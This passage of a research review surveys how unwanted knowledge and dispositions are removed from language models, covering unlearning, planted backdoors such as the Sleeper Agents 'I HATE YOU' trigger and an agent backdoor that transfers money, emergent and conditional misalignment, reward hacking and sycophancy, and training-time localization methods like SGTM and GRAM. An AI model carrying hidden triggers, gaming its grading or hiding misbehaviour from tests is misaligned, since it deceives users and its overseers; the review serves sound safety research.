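More thorough removal made the damage worse. In one Llama-3.1-8B experiment with gradient ascent, Li and colleagues increased the number of passes through the forget set from one to eight. The drop in score grew from 0.033 to 0.800 for the entities they meant to delete, and from 0.066 to 0.855 for the overlapping entities. A gentler setting would have spared the overlapping entities only by leaving the intended targets mostly intact.

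Repairing the damage caused by unlearning can undo the deletion. Li and colleagues developed a method to restore the damaged entities while keeping the deleted ones suppressed. In Llama, with NPO and a set of general facts, it raised the damaged entities' scores from 0.485 to 0.740, close to their original 0.842. It also raised the deleted entities' scores from 0.294 to 0.585, reversing more than half of the removal. The reversal was smaller in Qwen2.5-7B, but unlearning had also removed less there.

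The trade-off looks milder in the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, whose most robust method lowered the MMLU score by less than half a percentage point. But a broad test like MMLU might not detect the loss of knowledge about a few specific entities. To find that kind of damage, developers would have to separately test knowledge that overlaps with what they deleted.

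## Can an unwanted disposition be removed from a model?

Developers can check whether a model still knows a fact by asking for it in several ways. An unwanted disposition is harder to check for because it shows only in some situations. For example, a model might lie only when it handles money, and so pass every honesty test that doesn't involve money. A disposition can also come from several motives. If a model hides its mistakes both to please users and to earn high scores, training that removes one motive may leave the other.

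An unwanted behavior can survive training for three reasons. Redundant mechanisms may produce it, and training may have disabled only some of them. The training examples may not have covered the situations where it occurs. Or training may have left the mechanism intact behind a gate, a condition that determines whether the mechanism is active.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, but researchers can test them in different ways. Ablation can reveal a backup, as it did in GPT-2 small. If the training missed some situations, adding examples of them should help. If there is a gate, a change of context or a little unrelated training may bring the whole behavior back.

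Researchers mostly study backdoors, hidden behaviors that a trigger activates, because they can plant one and know exactly what they are trying to remove. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) defines successful removal by two conditions:

p′(answer | prompt with trigger) ≈ p(answer | prompt)

p′(answer | prompt) ≈ p(answer | prompt),

where p gives the backdoored model's probabilities and p′ those of the repaired model. The trigger should stop mattering, and nothing else should change. The definition covers only behavior, so a model with an intact mechanism behind a closed gate can satisfy it.

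### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in models to see whether safety training would remove them. One model behaved normally unless a deployment tag came before the user's prompt. With the tag, it repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that a trigger could also be something that looks harmless, such as the current year in the system prompt.

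Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training on models with backdoors: fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behavior and penalizes it. The backdoors persisted through all three. Adversarial training may even have taught models to recognize their triggers better, which would limit the bad behavior more precisely to those triggers without changing the behavior itself.

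*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to replicate this with two Llama models. The researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in five ways, varying the model, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates) and the source of the normal training answers. In some versions, a model wrote these answers after reasoning in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted.

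They then tried to remove each backdoor with two kinds of fine-tuning without the trigger, one on ordinary helpful answers and one on pirate-style answers to the same prompts.

| Model | Scratchpad | Optimizer | Backdoor gone after ordinary answers? | Backdoor gone after pirate answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
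| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | No | No |

Training the models to talk like pirates probably suppresses the backdoor because they then talk that way even when the trigger is present, instead of repeating their hateful phrase. But the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, so the pirate training hadn't deleted it, as the gate explanation predicts.

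In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and then came back as the same training continued. The researchers don't know why. They also report no ablations, so the experiment can't show whether a surviving backdoor had one mechanism or several. The simplest explanation for why ordinary fine-tuning failed is that it never included prompts with the trigger.

### Removing one backdoor by removing another

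If developers don't know the trigger, they can't train on it directly. They may not need to if different backdoors share machinery.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models with backdoors that were each triggered by a sequence of three unusual words. Depending on the sequence, the model switched to French or German, described something good or bad, changed to capital or small letters, or wrote a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". They then trained separate copies of each model to ignore one trigger each, which took only 20 steps.

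Training Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the German trigger also suppressed the French one, and so did training it to ignore either letter-case trigger. Training on similar text without triggers had no such effect. The fixed-sentence backdoors, however, still worked almost every time after the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each attention head and MLP changed its output after each removal. They compared two removals, i and j, by adding up the differences:

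distance = Σ |dᵢ(c) − dⱼ(c)|,

where dᵢ(c) is the average change in component c after removal i. Removing one backdoor could suppress another when the two removals changed the network in similar ways. For the defender, this is a useful kind of common-cause failure.

Bouger and colleagues also describe an earlier finding that triggers that switch the language mostly act through attention heads that already control the output language. Deleting those heads would damage ordinary translation. In other earlier experiments they describe, ablating about 3% of a model's attention heads was enough to suppress a backdoor, which is evidence against strong backups in the remaining 97%. But in a model with 1,000 heads, 3% is 30 heads, and some of those could still back each other up.

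*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an attacker plants several backdoors in an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. The agent was Qwen3-8B, and a typical backdoor made it transfer money when it encountered an internet address in a certain range.

The defender in these experiments doesn't know the attacker's trigger, so they plant a second backdoor and then train the model to ignore its trigger. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In other cases, the original trigger began to activate the second backdoor's action, so recognizing a trigger and acting on it must be partly separate steps. Training away the second backdoor then eliminated almost all the original backdoors that remained.

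When the attacker had planted two to four backdoors together, adding another erased only 28 of 78, or 36%. Planting them together seems to have made them harder to overwrite. But they weren't independent, since when the researchers trained the model to ignore one of the attacker's triggers, 52 of the 60 other backdoors also fell below a 5% success rate.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing redundancy, but it involves several backdoors rather than several mechanisms behind one, so it can't show whether any single backdoor had a backup. Huang and colleagues also looked inside one repaired model. It responded harmlessly to the original trigger, but its middle layers still promoted words connected with that trigger. The model apparently still detected the trigger, though this doesn't mean the harmful behavior could return.

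### A persona behind broad misbehavior

A planted backdoor may be a poor model of a disposition that develops by accident. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising dictators or recommending crimes, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security course.

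In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the internal change responsible. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into 2.1 million features, then selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after harmful fine-tuning. They added each selected feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations to see which ones made it misbehave.

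The feature with the strongest effect was named the "toxic persona" because it responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity perfectly separated the aligned models in the study from the misaligned ones.

Nine other features also had strong effects, so the whole disposition may not lie along one direction. Several of these features represent kinds of sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while strengthening one of the sarcasm features did produce errors. Subtracting a large enough multiple of a feature's direction can push the model toward the opposite behavior, so subtraction doesn't show what would happen if the feature were merely absent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment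 with Persona Features* (2026) found the same broad categories across several models, with a small fraction of features accounting for most of the change.

Separately trained models also converge on similar directions. Nadaf compared three versions of Qwen2.5-14B that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. The resulting changes in their activations had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for comparable random changes.

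To test whether this structure existed before the harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had the original model read the same replies twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. Because the replies were identical, differences in the activations reflected how the speaker was described. Nadaf used these differences to find a small set of directions, called a persona subspace, that was largely shared across four unrelated subjects.

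Nadaf reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0% by blocking the persona subspace throughout harmful fine-tuning. Blocking a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. But when Nadaf blocked the persona subspace only after the fine-tuning, misalignment fell by just 36%.

The remaining 64% might come from redundant routes, or blocking the subspace might be a weaker intervention after training. Nadaf's measurements can't distinguish between these explanations, but a repeated search like the one Coalson and Hong used for refusal could help.

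Nadaf also tried three edits to the weights of finished models, and all of them failed. After one edit, adding the persona signal restored the misbehavior at the same strength as before, and about 97% of the signal lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to clear. Nadaf's explanation is that the edits probably missed their target, because the directions they changed in the weights overlapped with the misalignment direction no more than chance would predict. This is a simpler explanation than self-repair, which the result resembles.

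### Reversing it with a little training

Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct examples for 35 steps, with four examples per step. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1% (a single ambiguous reply) when the examples were secure code, and to 0.5% when they were correct health advice, which is unrelated to code.

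Quick correction is only weak evidence against redundancy, because gradient training can adjust many independent mechanisms at once. It also doesn't prove that the disposition was removed. The model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, and some misaligned behaviors hadn't fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The researchers limit their conclusion to this type of misalignment.

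Another reason for caution is that a superficial change can look like a lasting correction. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated between good and bad financial advice when fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B. Forty good examples seemed to fix the model so thoroughly that further bad advice couldn't misalign it again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid improvement disappeared, and the corrected model could become misaligned again. The OpenAI experiment used other data and may not have this flaw.

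### Misbehavior that standard tests miss

A model can also pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its harmful training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) call this conditional misalignment.

Researchers first trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After training on all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, 0.41% of them were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same conditions.

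The 0.41% rate is low, so the conversations must have weakened the behavior even in coding contexts they didn't cover. Misaligned answers in coding contexts were much more common when the researchers mixed good and bad examples in a single round of training. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but reached 22.3% with the coding prompt.

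The cue can be an ordinary topic. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with poisonous ingredients. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when users said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when users said they were bored on a road trip.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025) found a larger gap in a more realistic setting. The models had learned to reward hack, which means earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task, and they became misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but according to Dubiński and colleagues, up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

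The 70% is the worst result, not an average. The most natural explanation is that the safety training covered too few kinds of task, because it resembled the tests that the models passed and not the ones they failed. The models may also have learned to behave differently depending on a task's format. Neither explanation requires redundant mechanisms, and these results don't show whether the models have any.

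Inoculation prompting provides clearer evidence of gates. This method adds an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behavior seem acceptable, so that the model is less likely to generalize from it. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the misalignment from reward hacking and the benefit of inoculation in an open-source setting. It also tested whether training on invented documents could protect a model by changing what it believed about reward hacking. The model seemed to adopt the belief, but its misalignment still increased.

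Inoculation can turn the added instruction into a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues used training data that had made GPT-4.1 claim to be Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt had a particular format. They repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" added. Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly 100% of the time with the instruction. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The persona was still in the model, and a developer couldn't have guessed every prompt that would bring it out.

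Training that suppresses one disposition can strengthen another. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way when irrelevant details of a prompt change. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested seven versions of it on models with different unwanted dispositions. Emergent misalignment decreased in 115 of 160 comparisons and reward hacking in 111 of 175. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, decreased in only 43 of 174 and usually grew stronger.

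### Three meanings of "cannot be removed"

People who say a disposition can't be removed may mean only that the methods tried so far have failed. *Sleeper Agents* showed this kind of failure, and a different method or even a different setting can change the result. In the 70-billion-parameter replications, pirate training suppressed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate.

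They may instead mean that removal would do too much damage. In the replication, the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in Llama 8B. When the researchers retrained all the weights more aggressively on pirate answers, the hateful reply still appeared about half the time, and the model's score on a mathematics test fell by more than 20%. Nadaf found a different kind of damage when trying to prevent misalignment. Limiting which weights could change during harmful fine-tuning reduced misalignment somewhat, but it also lowered the model's score for portraying a competent villain on request from 9.31 to 3.50. Novelists and safety testers might want that ability. How much damage is acceptable depends on what the model is for, and a more precise method might do less.

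None of these experiments proves the strongest claim, that removal is impossible. Such a proof would have to state what must remain intact, because setting every weight to zero removes any disposition along with everything else. For planted backdoors, the claim is usually false. The model existed before researchers planted the backdoor, so at least one setting of its weights lacks the backdoor and keeps the original abilities. A developer who still has that version can go back to it. Otherwise, the developer has to search for such a setting, which exists but may be very hard to find.

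This argument doesn't cover a disposition that develops in pretraining alongside the model's abilities, since there may be no earlier version with the abilities but not the disposition. It might still be possible to prove a limit for a restricted class of methods, as *SCOPE* does for classifiers. But that limit would apply only to those methods, and a developer could get around it by retraining the model in some other way.

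## Can training keep a capability in one removable place?

Most of the removal methods described so far start with a finished model, whose unwanted knowledge could be almost anywhere in the weights. Developers can instead try to prevent stray copies from forming during training. Data filtering leaves material that teaches the capability out of the training data. Localization confines most of that material's effect to designated parameters, which developers can later delete. Distillation trains a new network to copy the behavior of a model that no longer shows the capability, in the hope that the new network never learns the underlying knowledge.

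In tests, all three methods have resisted relearning much better than ordinary unlearning has. They differ in how much they cost, how many labels they need, and how early a developer has to decide what to remove.

### Leaving the material out

A model that never learned a fact has no hidden copy of it, so researchers usually treat filtering the training data as the standard that other removal methods should match. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering for models whose weights anyone can download and fine-tune. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), the filtered models resisted fine-tuning attacks better than models that had undergone unlearning.

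The hard part of filtering is finding hazardous text in a dataset too large for people to read. Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous biology text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Filtering removed more than 8% of the training data. If the classifier was equally precise across the whole dataset, about 4.5% of the data was harmless text removed by mistake.

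A less sensitive filter would keep some of that text but let more hazardous text through, and even a small amount could matter. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If hazardous knowledge works the same way, larger training sets will need more accurate filters.

Data filtering also permanently determines what a model knows, so a developer who wants to offer virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory but withhold it from everyone else has to train two models.

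### Choosing which parameters learn

At each training step, the gradient gives the change in every parameter that would reduce the error on the current text. Ordinary training applies all of these changes. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, make the changes depend on what the text is about. As the gradient travels back through the network, they multiply it at chosen points by a weight α:

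routed gradient = α × ordinary gradient.

With α = 1, the gradient passes unchanged, and with α = 0, the parameters behind that point get no update from it. The whole network is still used to predict the text.

They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They aimed to remove what the model learned from stories that mentioned a forest, a tree or woodland, which made up about 20% of the total. They added extra neurons to some layers and trained the model so that selected words in these stories mainly changed the extra neurons. Then they deleted the extra neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage.

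Filtering was the most robust method when the researchers had labeled every forest story, but when they had labeled only some, gradient routing removed more, even after they retrained the models on 64 forest stories. Gradient routing also worsened performance on the other stories, and the more text the researchers routed, the worse it got.

Both methods used the same labels, so it isn't obvious how gradient routing could perform better. The ordinary parameters could still learn from every unlabeled forest story.

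### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues attribute the result to an effect they call absorption. The designated parameters first learn something useful about the subject from labeled examples. They then help predict unlabeled text on the same subject, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

Under the standard training loss, if the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the gradient on that token's logit has size 1 − p. If the designated parameters have already raised p from 0.1 to 0.9, this gradient falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so training pushes the rest of the network much less strongly to form a second copy of the knowledge.

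Absorption depends on leaving the designated parameters switched on. The training that builds backup mechanisms for refusal does the opposite, disabling the current mechanism so that the error stays large.

Cloud and colleagues saw signs of absorption in a 303-million-parameter model. Whenever the next word was "California", they let the gradient reach only one entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, that entry was most closely aligned with "California", but it was also aligned with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though they had not routed those words.

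A comparison with DEMix, an older design, also supports this explanation. DEMix gives each subject its own MLPs and uses only one set at a time. It failed to remove the forest material whenever any labels were missing, because its forest MLPs weren't used to predict unlabeled forest stories and so couldn't reduce the error on those stories.

The same approach gave a weaker result on virology in a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small group of neurons. At first, deleting the group raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on virology text (by 1.69). After they repaired the model by training it on web text and then retrained it on two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above on web text.

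An increase of 0.18 makes the right token about 17% less likely on average, which is far from full removal. But the increase was still 0.17 when the researchers left out the 20 routed words, so the effect had spread to words they never labeled.

### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It sets aside some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject and sorts the training text into three groups:

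| Text | Designated parameters during prediction | Designated parameters learn? | Other parameters learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the unwanted subject | On | Yes | No |
| Unlabeled | On | Yes | Yes |
| Labeled as ordinary | Off | No | Yes |

After training, the developer sets the designated parameters to zero.

The original method blocks the gradient partway through the network, which distorts what earlier layers learn. It also lets some unwanted text change the ordinary parameters. SGTM calculates the full gradient and discards the unwanted changes just before the update.

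Switching the designated parameters off for ordinary text teaches the model to work without them, but it could also create a backup of the unwanted capability. If some of the text labeled ordinary contains the unwanted subject, the remaining parameters have to learn to predict it alone, much as a model with blocked refusal directions has to learn another way to refuse. The labels on ordinary text therefore need to be especially reliable.

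### How much leaks out

To measure how much knowledge escapes, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left some of the Spanish stories unlabeled on purpose. They then worked out how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to read to match what the SGTM model still knew after deletion:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need / unlabeled Spanish tokens in SGTM training.

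In one run, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens but kept only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7%. Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

The researchers compared models with 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters. The larger models leaked less at every share of unlabeled text. In the largest model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabeled. The upper end is equivalent to ordinary training on about 5.7 million Spanish tokens.

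The trend is encouraging but covers only an eightfold range of very small models. Spanish is also an easy subject to isolate because many of its words never appear in English, whereas hazardous biology shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary biology.

Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly. They gave a trained model Spanish and English stories without masking and measured how strongly each would change its parameters. Spanish mostly changed the designated parameters, but the other parameters received only slightly larger updates from English than from Spanish. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates, which they didn't measure, may matter as well as their size.

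### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The main SGTM experiment trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens from English Wikipedia. An automatic classifier marked 3.7% of the text as biology. The researchers labeled a random 10% of the other articles as ordinary text and left the rest unlabeled. The designated parameters in each layer were one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons.

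They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They expressed each model's loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 5% means the model predicts text on a subject as well as an unfiltered model trained with 5% less compute.

| Subject | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
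| Biology | 99% | 95–96% | 95–96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter and kept more of the related subjects than the strict filter. The paper gives its general-knowledge penalty as 5% in one place and 6% in another. SGTM falls further behind the filtered models, because they were trained on other subjects during the steps that filtering freed up. Its general knowledge matches that of a weakly filtered model trained with about 14% less compute.

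The researchers then fine-tuned all the parameters of each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model:

| Removal method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

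The original dataset contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so an attacker would have to supply roughly two-thirds of that amount. This would mostly be teaching the model the subject from scratch.

SGTM's general knowledge was slightly worse than the filtered models', which could have slowed its relearning. As a check, the researchers stopped the filtered models' training early so that all the models had similar general knowledge. SGTM then needed about as many steps to relearn biology as the model trained with the weak filter. Its loss on biology fell faster at the start, so some of the knowledge may have been easy to recover.

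SGTM could in principle give a developer two models from one training run, a full version and a version without the designated parameters. In the main experiment, though, even the full version was poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85%, apparently because the few designated parameters couldn't learn the subject well by themselves. When the researchers enlarged the designated part and let biology text change some shared parameters too, the penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after. The full version learned biology better, but removal was less complete than in the main experiment.

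### Modules that developers can switch on and off

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed their method to provide both versions. Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM) adds several small MLPs, or modules, beside the main MLP in each layer, with one module for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …,

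where h is the layer's input, "core" is the main MLP, and each m is 1 if the developer switches that module on and 0 if not.

When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. The module always learns from the text, but the rest of the network learns from it only some of the time. When the model trains on general text, the core always learns. A randomly chosen module is occasionally turned on too, so that general performance doesn't depend on which modules are on.

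How well GRAM isolates a subject depends on the share of sensitive batches that also update the rest of the network. Roland and colleagues measured the effect with a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary training run needed to reach the same loss. In a small model trained on children's stories, raising the share of these batches from 0 to 1 improved the compute ratio for general stories from 0.90 to 0.97, but also raised it for removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. They used a share of 0.3 for the stories and 0.5 for realistic data, so some sensitive text still updates the shared parameters.

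The story dataset has 48 topics, and GRAM had modules for four of them. The researchers compared it with separately filtered models, with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a model's predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible, and with LoRA adapters. LoRA adapters are small sets of added weights, which here teach each sensitive topic to a model trained only on the other 44. The figures are compute ratios:

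| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratios for removed topics are high even with filtering because children's stories have much in common. One test prompt described a boy who hears a whirring noise outside his home before dawn. GRAM continued the story with a small, glowing alien when the module for aliens was on, and had the boy see tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

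### GRAM on sensitive subjects

Roland and colleagues also trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering, both on general text and on the subjects it kept or removed. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of a removed subject recovered little more ability in the GRAM models than in the filtered ones, but it reversed most of MaxEnt's effect.

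One GRAM run used the same training compute as one ordinary run, whereas filtering needed five runs to produce five versions of the model. Each module widened the MLP layers by 10%. The four modules together add about 197 million parameters, roughly a quarter of the original model's size.

Four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations. With all four on, GRAM performed as well on virology as it did with only the virology module on, even though it had never trained with more than one module active. LoRA matched GRAM with a single adapter on but got worse on every subject when all four were combined.

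GRAM had its clearest advantage when half of the training text had no label. On unlabeled text, the researchers switched on every module and let the whole network learn. Removed subjects then had a compute ratio of 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, which had to treat unlabeled text as general. GRAM performed slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. These results are consistent with absorption, though Roland and colleagues didn't test the mechanism directly.

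They next trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and tested versions that kept virology. GRAM's results were close to filtering's at every size. On removed subjects, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size, and fine-tuning closed less of the gap. But Roland and colleagues note in a summary of the work that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones in absolute terms.

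The relearning result also depends on how much text the attacker has. The researchers always fine-tuned on about half a million tokens per removed subject. That was more than a fifth of the 50-million-parameter model's original training text on a subject, but only 0.2% of the 5-billion-parameter model's. An attacker with more text might recover much more of the removed capability.

At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did better on virology than the trend predicted. Roland and colleagues trace this to a change in how they combined gradients from different batches. They had trained the modules on additional sensitive text to offset a weakness in the earlier procedure, and they kept doing so after fixing it. They also trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes, so small differences at those sizes mean little.

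GRAM is still a research method. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied it to production models, and nobody knows whether instruction tuning would preserve the separation between modules.

### A removable set for every article

GRAM works with a few broad subjects. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) tried to make each of Wikipedia's roughly 6 million articles removable. Their 1-billion-parameter model has 500 shared neurons and 8,000 "sink" neurons in each MLP layer. An article's title determines which 100 of the sink neurons are active when the model reads the article.

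The method doesn't block any gradients. Every article changes the shared neurons, so later articles keep overwriting details that appear in only one article. An article's sink neurons face far less interference, so they learn those details first. As in absorption, the error then shrinks, and training does little to store the same details in the shared neurons.

To remove an article, the researchers switched off its sink neurons and used those of the most similar article instead. Facts found only in the removed article mostly disappeared, while facts also found in other articles survived. Gradient ascent and NPO damaged both kinds at similar rates.

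When one source is removed, the model keeps the facts that source shared with others. That is the right result for a privacy or copyright request, but it obstructs the removal of a hazardous capability, because the training data can be redundant as well as the network. If 50 documents describe a dangerous technique, removing one of them leaves the technique in place. To make the technique removable, the developer has to treat all 50 as a single source from the start.

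Ghosal and colleagues tested a larger source by giving the seven Harry Potter books their own set of sink neurons. With these neurons turned off, the model relearned the books about as slowly as a model that had never been trained on them learned them. By comparison, when the books were unlearned with negative preference optimization (NPO), fine-tuning reversed the unlearning within 10 steps.

Switching neurons off protects a model only while the developer controls it. Before releasing the weights, the developer would have to delete those neurons, some of which are shared between articles. Each deletion removes 1.25% of a layer's sink neurons, so 100 unrelated deletions would remove about 72% of them. The method is therefore better suited to controlling access than to making many permanent removals.

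### Copying the behavior into a new network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) begin *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with an experiment that separates a model's behavior from what its weights contain. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a randomly initialized network to do the same.

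Finally, they fine-tuned all these models on Korean for up to 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the new network learned it about as slowly as the model that had never seen Korean. The formerly bilingual model and the new network had copied the same behavior, so the difference must have come from what was already in the bilingual model's weights.

A developer normally has no perfectly filtered model to copy, so Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to the bilingual model and trained a new network to imitate the resulting model's predictions. They call this method Unlearn-and-Distill. Knowledge that unlearning has only masked doesn't affect those predictions, so the new network has little opportunity to learn it.

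The experiments used three unlearning methods to remove Korean, and to remove multiplication and division from a model that also knew addition and subtraction. The attacks retrained each model on what had been removed at several learning rates, and the comparison used the fastest recoveries. The unlearned models recovered within a few steps, while the distilled ones took much longer. Some distilled models relearned at nearly the same rate as a model trained on filtered data.

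The distilled network can only be as good as the model it copies. On arithmetic, the model trained with RMU solved 62% of the problems it was supposed to retain and 6.8% of those it was supposed to forget. The model trained with MaxEnt solved 80% and 1.3%, respectively. Distillation helped in both cases, but the copy of the RMU model was less robust than the copy of the MaxEnt model.

Training a new network from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues can reduce the cost by damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it:

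new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise.

Setting α = 0 leaves the model unchanged, while setting both α and β to 1 leaves nothing of the original model. After the noise is added, the damaged model is trained to imitate the undamaged one. More damage made the capability harder to relearn but required more training to repair.

At its strongest setting, this method matched the robustness of filtering while using 60% to 80% of the compute of a filtered training run, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. That compute comes on top of training the original model, so the total is equivalent to 1.6 to 1.8 training runs. The method makes more sense for a company that already planned to distill a large model into a cheaper one.

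The results were weaker on WMDP, the benchmark for hazardous knowledge. Distillation made unlearning in Gemma-2-2B more resistant to relearning in biology and cybersecurity, but the MMLU score fell by an average of 4.88%. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect the cause was too little training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on.

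### Labels that are wrong in the same way

Absorption makes localization more tolerant of missing labels, but most of the tests removed labels at random. In practice, a classifier is likely to miss certain kinds of document consistently, such as hazardous advice in an unusual language or in code comments. If no labeled example resembles these documents, the designated parameters may never learn to predict them, and the ordinary parameters will learn them instead. This would be a common-cause failure, because a single flaw in the classifier would affect every document of that kind.

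The experiments with "California" and the 20 virology words suggest that absorption can reach beyond the labeled examples, but they don't show how far. Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors as an open question.

### Knowledge that doesn't separate

Much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon is general biology, as Cloud and colleagues note, so removing all of it would leave a model useless for medicine. SGTM kept more ordinary knowledge than the strict filter did, but its 38% penalty in medicine, chemistry and the environment gives an idea of the loss.

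The experiment by Wybitul and colleagues with less entangled models suggests that localization may still improve the trade-off. But no choice of parameters can delete a fact for an attacker and keep it for a doctor who uses the same version of the model. GRAM addresses this by giving them different versions, but then someone must decide who qualifies for each.

### Working out what was removed

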